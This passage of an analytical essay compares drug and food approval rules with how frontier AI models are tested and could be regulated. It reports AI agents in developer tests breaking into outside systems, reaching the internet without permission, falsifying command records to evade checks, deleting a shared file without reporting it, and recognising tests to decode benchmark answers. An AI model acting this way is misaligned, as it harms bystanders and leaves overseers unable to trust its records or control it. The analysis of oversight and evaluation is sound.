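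Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. Its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The company still believes that proper isolation of the tests would have prevented the break-ins. That seems right, but a developer can't rely on perfect isolation, just as TeGenero couldn't rely on tests in monkeys to predict how its drug would affect people.

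These episodes are awkward for supporters of approval, because a law that required tests of dangerous abilities would also require companies to run some of the most hazardous experiments. Giving the tests to a government body would not remove the hazard. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident on 4 August 2026, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. In October, Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) reported a further disclosure about Anthropic's tests.

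### Would an outside authority have stopped the tests?

An AI version of the IND could have required each developer to show how it would isolate a test, who would monitor it, and what would make the developer stop it. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

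In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. In a drug trial, a company must report a serious and unexpected suspected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of establishing that it qualifies. A similar duty could have brought the agents' behaviour to a regulator's attention in June. But that would have helped only if somebody had recognised the importance of what the team had seen, and the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' messages. OpenAI fixed the immediate fault and restarted the tests.

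Both developers eventually stopped work themselves. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. These pauses had real downsides for the companies, but the companies decided when to start and end them, whereas the FDA makes both decisions for a clinical hold.

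### Staged release and the 14-day wait

Developers have their own versions of trial phases. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, while it watched for misuse. More recently, developers have given models to selected partners first. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to 40 large technology firms so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access anyway, reportedly through a system for Anthropic's outside contractors. OpenAI also first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview.

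Restricted access resembles an early trial in that few people use the product and the developer can learn from them. But a drug company states in advance what it will measure in a trial, and the FDA can stop it from going further. An AI developer can widen access whenever it likes. It can also narrow access. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models.

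In the same announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic, which he runs, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for capabilities research, meaning work to make AI more capable. The company presented this as an experiment, alongside a delay to its next training run. Amodei also called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) puts the proposed legal restriction at 60 to 90 days.

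This wait is the closest AI equivalent to the FDA's 30 days, and it usefully applies before a new model starts helping to build the next one. But the FDA reviews an application during its 30 days and can refuse permission. Anthropic's rule gives no outside authority that power, and the company can drop the rule. Fourteen days might be enough to find an obvious fault, but could be too short to find problems that develop slowly. The agents in OpenAI's tests took about two weeks from their first unauthorised message to their first unauthorised internet access, and nearly two months to reach Hugging Face.

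Developers could borrow more from the rules that followed TGN1412. The equivalents of a drug's dose are how long a model works on a problem, how many copies run at once and which tools they can use, all of which testers can control. OpenAI found that some agents pursued riskier strategies as they used more reasoning effort, and that agents working on separate tasks encouraged one another. A cautious test would therefore start with one agent and a small amount of computing power, and people would review the record before increasing either. This approach could still miss a model that behaves well at low settings but badly at high ones, much as TGN1412 had different effects in monkeys and humans.

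### People who never joined the experiment

The six men in London had volunteered and had doctors beside them, but Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and found out only when OpenAI came forward, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed anything.

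The number of people an AI experiment puts at risk is also hard to limit. A phase I trial can harm only those who receive the drug, whereas Anthropic's internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. The harm in these cases was modest, but no protocol had capped it.

US drug law allows some research on people who can't consent, such as unconscious patients in an emergency. Among other conditions, the researchers must consult the community beforehand, and the treatment must offer participants a prospect of benefit. A cybersecurity test offers no such benefit to a company that it accidentally affects. A regulator licensing such tests would therefore do better to ask for evidence that they can't reach outsiders than to ask what level of risk outsiders should accept.

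## What a drug or food application must prove

Patients often get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug they are testing. American law therefore requires "substantial evidence" that a drug will have the effect its label claims. The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug works. Under FDA regulations, these investigations must distinguish the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies, adds that proof of effectiveness is not enough for approval, because the agency must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks.

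### How a trial isolates the effect of a drug

A trial needs a control group so that researchers can see what would have happened without the drug. The controls may take a placebo, a different dose, an established medicine or nothing. A company can also compare its patients with people outside the trial, but those people may have been sicker to begin with or received different care. The FDA sometimes accepts such comparisons, for example when the course of the disease is well known and the effect is too large for bias to explain.

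Randomisation means chance decides which patients get the drug. It stops doctors from giving the drug to the patients they expect to do best, and in a large trial it tends to balance differences that nobody thought to measure. Blinding means neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking the drug. It can fail if an obvious side effect reveals who is. That matters a great deal if the trial measures how far people walk in six minutes, since a patient who knows she is on the new drug may try harder.

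The company must also choose its primary endpoint, the main outcome it will measure, and its method of analysis before it sees the results. If it could test a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes and report whichever looked best, it would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The FDA prefers endpoints that reflect how patients feel, function or survive. It also accepts some surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory measurement that predicts a benefit, because they can produce results sooner. But a drug may improve the measurement and still harm the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs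 suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but by the time of the trial's 1991 report, 63 of 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

The usual significance threshold is 0.025, one-sided, which means that a drug that does nothing would pass by chance at most 2.5% of the time. The chance that a drug that passes is useless can be higher than 2.5%, because it also depends on what share of the drugs that companies test work. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 drugs if each trial had a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works.

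| Drugs that really work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | One | 90 | 22.5 | 20% |
| 100 of 1,000 | Two | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | One | 450 | 12.5 | 2.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | Two | 405 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

A second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs, but it also rejects another tenth of the working ones. The case for requiring it is strongest in fields where most candidates fail.

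### Does the FDA still want two trials?

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials. Since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" when it judges these sufficient. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one adequate and well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence would be the agency's default requirement for new products. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

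The policy was still in place in early December 2026, but its legal basis was weak. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* describes it as a change in the FDA's practice, not in the law. The FDA supported the policy in June with the draft guide, which explains how a company can rely on one trial. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) reads the draft as making one trial the new default, though the draft does not use that word. Public comments closed on 22 September. The FDA had not issued a final version by early December, and even a final version would not bind the agency.

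Both officials have since left their posts. Makary resigned in May, and his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective on 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). In July the FDA disowned some of the policies that Makary's team had announced in journals. DeGette (2026, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*) told a House hearing that the agency had responded to her complaint about such announcements by saying they were not guidance and did not communicate its policy. The articles named in RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* concerned cell therapies and treatments for rare genetic conditions, not the one-trial default.

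The change is modest because single-trial approvals were already common. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with a single pivotal trial, the kind on which approval chiefly depends. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, by Stanford's Robert Kaplan (2026), found that from 2017 on, approvals most often rested on one study. Cancer specialists have worked this way for years, and BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes the policy as extending the practice to other fields.

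Prasad and Makary argue that two trials made more sense when companies tested substances without understanding how they worked. Researchers can now check whether a drug hits its target and changes the body as expected, which adds to the evidence from the trial. A pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. They add that two badly designed trials can both mislead, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. They would still ask for more evidence when a drug's mechanism is unclear or when the trial relied on a surrogate endpoint.

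Understanding a drug's mechanism is useful but protects patients less than they suggest. Doctors had a convincing biological explanation for why encainide and flecainide should save lives, and it took a controlled trial to show that it was wrong. Makary has also argued that one well-designed trial can achieve the same statistical power as two, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. It can, but matching two trials' protection against chance findings would require a significance threshold of about 0.0006 instead of 0.025. Keeping a 90% chance of success at that threshold takes nearly twice as many patients, so the single trial would be almost as large as the two combined.

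A second trial also protects against errors not caused by chance. The FDA notes that two trials with different designs are less likely to share a hidden flaw. Clinical Supply Leader gives an example in which each trial has a 4% chance of a supply or conduct failure that seriously compromises its data. If the two trials are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.16%.

Other critics objected mainly to how the officials made the change. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and said it was dangerous to transform drug review through a two-page opinion article. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) also quotes the former commissioner Robert Califf, who found the approach reasonable but wanted more detail. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, named the policy and its announcement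 among his reasons for leaving. STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* reports that legal experts were unsure whether the agency could disregard the two-trial standard altogether.

Europe has not followed. The EMA has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but it asks for exceptionally compelling results that are statistically much stronger than usual. In September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default, according to Clinical Supply Leader. The evidence suggests that one trial can be enough when it is large, its results are strong and related drugs already work. Requiring only one trial as a general rule means more wrongful approvals, but fewer wrongful refusals and lower costs.

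### How regulators know that the record is true

A well-designed trial doesn't help regulators if the company hides it or someone invents the data. Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most trials beyond phase I on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. They must generally post the results within a year of finishing. Registration makes it harder to hide a failed trial or change its endpoint afterwards.

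In 2008, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals had published all but one of those. Of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable, journals had left 22 unpublished and had published 11 in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded, when the FDA considered only about half of them positive. Trial registration has not fully solved the problem, since Kaplan found that results still appeared later than the one-year limit on average.

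Good laboratory practice is a set of rules for safety studies on animals, cells and chemicals. A laboratory must write a plan before the study, record any departure from it, keep the original data and have a separate quality unit check the work. The FDA introduced these rules in the late 1970s after inspectors found fraud at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that tested drugs and pesticides for many manufacturers. Among other things, its staff had replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. The rules make it much harder to invent a result, because an inspector can trace each number in the final report back to an animal and a date, but they do not guarantee that the study was designed to answer a good question.

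Good clinical practice is a similar set of standards for trials on people. It covers consent, staff training and record-keeping, so that inspectors can check the company's data against hospital records. The FDA inspects a sample of trial sites. In 2002 its inspectors visited an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 patients in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other doctor in the study. They found that she had invented patients, and she later went to prison. The chance of a visit discourages fraud, and inspectors can concentrate on sites whose numbers look odd.

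The FDA also receives the raw data, meaning each patient's records, so its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis. This guards against a company that leaves out patients with unfavorable results or chooses a flattering statistical method. European regulators have relied more on companies' own analyses. The EMA may ask for raw data at any time, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations*, but it began with a pilot in which companies could submit the data voluntarily. Citeline's *Amgen’s Lung Cancer Treatment And Two Orphans Among Drugs Awaiting EMA Verdict* reports that the agency now aims for routine submission by 2028.

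### Food: hazard, dose and exposure

EFSA asks whether the whole population, including children and people who eat a lot of the product, could consume a food additive every day without harm. It does not weigh health benefits against risks, because an additive doesn't have to treat disease. It separately considers the kind of damage the substance can do (the hazard), the dose at which the damage begins, and how much people will actually consume (the exposure). A pinch of salt, for example, poses little risk even though large amounts are hazardous.

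For many substances, scientists feed groups of rats different daily amounts for 90 days, then compare their growth, blood and organs with those of rats that received none. The highest dose that causes no harmful effect is the no-observed-adverse-effect level. Scientists usually divide it by 100 to get the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

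Suppose the no-effect dose is 50 mg per kg of body weight per day. The calculation is:

- 50 mg ÷ 100 = 0.5 mg per kg of body weight per day
- 0.5 mg × 60 kg = 30 mg per day for an adult who weighs 60 kg

A child who weighs 15 kg could have only 7.5 mg. If a soft drink contained 20 mg of the additive per litre, the adult would reach the limit at 1.5 litres and the child at 375 ml, slightly more than a standard can. EFSA uses national diet surveys to estimate whether heavy consumers would exceed the limit. If they would, the Commission can allow less of the additive in each product or ban it from some foods.

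The factor of 100 is the product of two factors of ten. One allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed the hundredfold margin in 1954, largely as a matter of judgement. Later research gave it some support. Rats generally clear chemicals from their bodies faster than people do, relative to their weight, which explains a factor of about four. Toxicologists multiply this by 2.5 to allow for differences in how strongly the tissues react, which gives the first factor of ten.

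The factor is a convention, and scientists can change it when they have better data or see a particular danger. It also depends on people reacting in broadly the same way as the animals, which they did not do with TGN1412, the antibody in the London trial.

Using the no-effect dose can also reward a company for poor research, because a small or careless study is more likely to miss a harmful effect and so produce a higher "safe" dose. EFSA therefore prefers to fit a curve to all the results and estimate the dose that causes a small, fixed amount of harm. It uses the lower end of the statistical range around that estimate, so a company with poor data gets a stricter limit.

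EFSA will not set an acceptable daily intake for some hazards. In 2021 it concluded that it could not rule out damage to DNA from titanium dioxide, a white colouring, and the EU banned it in food the following year. EFSA did not need to prove that the colouring had made anyone ill. US law has an even stricter rule, which bans additives and colourings that cause cancer in animals, regardless of how much people consume. In January 2025 the FDA used this rule to withdraw permission for the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency says does not occur in humans. Rules based on hazard alone are simple to apply, but they can prohibit things that pose little risk.

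### The dispute over feeding studies for modified crops

This method is harder to apply to a whole food. EU Regulation 503/2013 required companies to feed each newly modified crop to rodents for 90 days, even if its chemical composition looked normal. EFSA had previously recommended such studies only when other evidence raised concern.

Testing is scientifically difficult because a rat cannot eat a hundred times the human portion of maize. In the EU-funded G-TwYST studies, maize made up at most half of the diet, because more might have made the animals ill through poor nutrition. A young rat eats roughly 90 g of food per kg of its weight each day, so half of that would be about 45 g of maize per kg, equivalent to 2.7 kg a day for a 60 kg person. Dividing by the usual safety margin of 100 would leave a daily allowance of 27 g, even if the maize were harmless. That margin therefore cannot work,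 and the studies can detect only fairly large effects.

The G-TwYST researchers found no harm from the modified maize they tested, and concluded that routine feeding studies add little without a specific reason to suspect a problem. Researchers on GRACE, an earlier EU-funded project, had reached much the same conclusion. Supporters of compulsory feeding studies argue that modifying a crop might have unexpected effects, which chemists would miss because they only measure the substances they choose to look for. The requirement also reassured a sceptical public. But the case against routine studies is stronger, because a test that would probably miss a small effect offers little reassurance when it finds nothing. The studies also cost money and kill animals.

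### Notifying studies before they begin

A company that pays for safety studies can repeat one until it gets a good result and submit only that one. Suppose each study has a 50% chance of detecting a substance's harm. A company that runs three studies has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one that finds no harm. Every number in that study could be true, and an inspector who checked it would find nothing wrong.

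The EU's Transparency Regulation, adopted in 2019 after a long public dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate, tries to prevent this. Since 27 March 2021, a company has had to notify EFSA of any study it commissions to support a future application, before the study begins. The laboratory must notify EFSA too, so the company cannot easily hide a study. When the application arrives, EFSA checks it against the list of notified studies. If a study is missing from either one without a good reason, the application is invalid until the company corrects the omission, which can delay the start of the assessment by months.

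The regulation also requires EFSA to publish the studies and data in an application early in its assessment, except for information that it accepts as confidential, such as details of a manufacturing process. Outside scientists can then find errors or point to evidence that the company left out. This guards against a different abuse, in which a company relies on weak studies that outsiders cannot read. One drawback is that competitors can learn from research they did not pay for, although the regulation does not give them the right to use that research in their own applications.

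A company could avoid notification by calling an early study exploratory and claiming that it was not meant to support an application. Even so, notification takes little effort and addresses a serious problem, and it could transfer to AI. A developer could tell a regulator which test it was about to run and what result would count as a failure. It would be hard to decide what counts as one study, since developers can run automated tests thousands of times while they build a model.

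### The rule of three

Honest and complete data may still come from too few people to reveal a rare harm. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in a proportion *p* of patients. The chance that one patient escapes it is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* patients in a trial escape it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

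(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and therefore:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a company gives a drug to 3,000 people and none suffers liver failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The trial cannot rule out a harm that strikes 1 in 1,000 patients, because a harm at that rate would still have a 5% chance of producing no cases. If a million people then took the drug, about 1,000 could suffer liver failure. A harm that strikes 1 in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of producing no cases among the 3,000.

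Real trials often provide weaker evidence than this. In a trial of 3,000 people, half may take a placebo, which raises the upper bound to 1 in 500. International guidelines for drugs taken long-term for non-life-threatening conditions suggest that about 1,500 people should take the drug before approval, but only 100 of them for a full year. A harm that takes a year to develop could still affect 3% of patients even if none of those 100 suffers it. A common problem such as a heart attack is even harder to link to a drug, because some people in both groups will have one anyway.

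The same arithmetic explains why toxicologists give animals large doses. A typical 90-day study has 20 rats at each dose, so even if none falls ill, the true rate of harm at that dose could be as high as about 14%. No company could afford enough rats to detect an effect that occurs in 1 in 100,000 at the dose people consume. Researchers therefore raise the dose to make harm common enough to see, then use the safety factor to work back to a human dose.

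The rule also matters for the one-trial default. A single trial usually means fewer patients, so it leaves a higher upper bound on rare harms even when it proves that the drug works. The FDA acknowledges that a trial large enough to prove effectiveness may be too small or too short to establish safety, and that a company may then need to run a larger trial or a second one.

Adding patients helps only if they resemble the people who will use the product. Trials often leave out pregnant women, frail older people and patients who take several other medicines. The formula is valid only if the patients are a random sample of future users. A trial of 30,000 healthy adults could find no cases of a harm that is common among people with kidney disease.

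## What tests of a frontier AI model can prove

Drug law requires controlled trials, but no law yet prescribes a set of studies for a frontier AI model. The closest thing to a dossier is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, its faults and how it was tested. Outside evaluators also publish reports. A regulator could use these documents to assemble an AI dossier with dangerous-capability tests, trials with human novices, attacks on the model's safeguards and tests of its conduct. A safety case would connect the results in an argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The dossier might have to cover many dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers cyberattacks, manipulation, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

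### How testers produce the evidence

Cyber abilities are among the easiest to measure, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on its work with OpenAI, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many such challenges test one skill at a time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, moved from puzzles to cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and largely left out the monitoring that real defenders do. One AISI range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts.

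Controlled trials with novices measure how much a model helps a person. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average, and those with the model scored 63%.

A good plan on paper does not guarantee success in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt virology laboratory tasks with or without AI models. About 5% of those with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without. That is roughly four people against five, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The results came out in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. A drug stays the same during a long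 trial, but by the end of an eight-month AI trial, few people may still use the model tested.

Testers also try to jailbreak the model, which means tricking it into answering requests it would normally refuse. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Results on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones, so some evaluators hold public contests. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security startup, ran one with AISI in which people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. The Decoder reported that attackers got every model to break its own rules at least once.

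The models have become harder to break since then, though unevenly. In a November 2026 contest listed in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the weakest. Even at 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once, if the attempts were independent. The developer would need to notice that person and block the account well before then, and a test of the model alone does not show whether it would.

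A model can also misbehave when its user means no harm. To test for this, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, and found that it stayed within the limits of its assignment better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers still caught it exceeding those limits. These findings are compatible, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still do things it shouldn't.

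### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges the institute had planted a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to see whether models could find and use a way through such a network on their own.

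The institute built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The work took five months. Each model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the testers gave the models this objective and nothing else.

| Model | Successful runs, of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
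|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The medians give a better idea of what to expect than the run the headlines focused on, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

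Those conditions included a network configuration error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The result is therefore much better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

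The simulated company had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud services or real employees. Thesis9 points out that this gave the models fewer ways to break in but also less to search.

The institute had also switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. The tests took place on 10–13 November, before GPT-6.2 Astra was released (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted broader cyber help. Whether a criminal could use the public version to break into a real company depends on those safeguards, the company's defenders and the criminal's skill, none of which this test measured.

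The result is very strong evidence of ability, though. The institute calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget, better tools or a human guide might have improved the models' performance. The result supports OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A regulator could reasonably use such a test to decide that a model needs the strictest review, but would need other evidence to decide whether to allow its release.

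### Comparing models from different companies

Drug regulators can compare two medicines when researchers have tested them on the same disease in the same way. Developers of AI models often design their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. A tracker from the startup Gray Swan runs the same tests on models from many companies. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task or get a good score.

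Gray Swan tests each agent on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
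|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These are 8 of the 20 models tested, including the best and the worst. Some of the figures come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google made both the worst model and one that cheated in only 8% of runs, so a regulator could not judge a model by which company made it.

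The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be an accident of the test, and it shows that one evaluator can measure a kind of misconduct across an industry. The difference between 0.8% and 1.1% probably means little. The 25 scenarios cover a tiny part of what agents do, and an evaluator using different scenarios might rank the models differently. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the scenarios are fair.

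### Models that recognise a test

A pill has the same chemistry inside and outside a trial, but a product that can detect a test can behave differently during it. In 2015 American regulators exposed Volkswagen for programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model might do something similar even if nobody programmed it to.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a difficult question from BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, when it began to reason that the question might come from a test. It then identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them.

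Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face already had the answers that OpenAI's test required. Gans and Holden (2026) explain in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that the agents kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained those answers and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Some agents developed ways to falsify the record of their commands. If a model can do this, a clean test record is weaker evidence than it looks.

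Testers can make tests more realistic, as OpenAI did when it used its employees' actual coding tasks. They can also look inside the model. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to recognise artificial situations, and the model then misbehaved more often in some tests. A regulator could ask for results with and without this suppression, though the method works only for patterns that researchers have found. Gans and Holden calculate that even rare random audits can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which runs the auditors will check. That is a good reason to keep test records on a system the agent can't reach.

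### Abilities that testers miss

A model can fail a test because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped it too soon. In March 2026 the British institute reported that raising a model's limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved its performance on the institute's earlier cyber ranges by up to 59%. The institute saw no sign of the improvement levelling off, and anyone able to pay for the extra tokens could raise the limit in the same way.

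GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-6.2 Astra's success. The institute acknowledged that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The number of attempts was also small, and a model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a true success rate as high as 22% under those exact conditions.

To reduce this error, developers can give testers a version of the model without safeguards, good tools and a generous budget. Testers should report how the score changes as they spend more, because a score that is still rising when the money runs out has not reached its limit. A regulator could also add a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous when it comes close to a threshold. But AI evaluators, unlike toxicologists with their factor of 100, have no research to guide the size of that margin.

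### Benchmarks that leak or wear out

Once a model scores 100% on a test, the test can no longer measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity benchmark. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer problems may have been harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the perfect score was a poor guide to how the model would perform on new vulnerabilities.

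Agents may also look up the answers during a test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every record. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. When the models were told that cheating was prohibited and would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the stricter instructions.

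Fresh, private questions help with both problems, and cutting off internet access prevents agents from searching for solutions. Testers can also read the records afterwards. NIST, the US standards institute, used an automated tool to look for cheating in old test records and had people confirm each case the tool found, but warned that it could have missed others. AISI likewise treats the cheating rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds. Reviewing the records is worth the effort because a regulator who saw only the 41.5% would have badly overestimated what the models could do without help.

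### Results that change with the setting

Tools can greatly change a model's score. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported 40% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 53% when the model could use tools such as web search. Results can also change between versions of a model. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten. That difference could easily be luck, but the newer version also solved an industrial range that no earlier model had solved.

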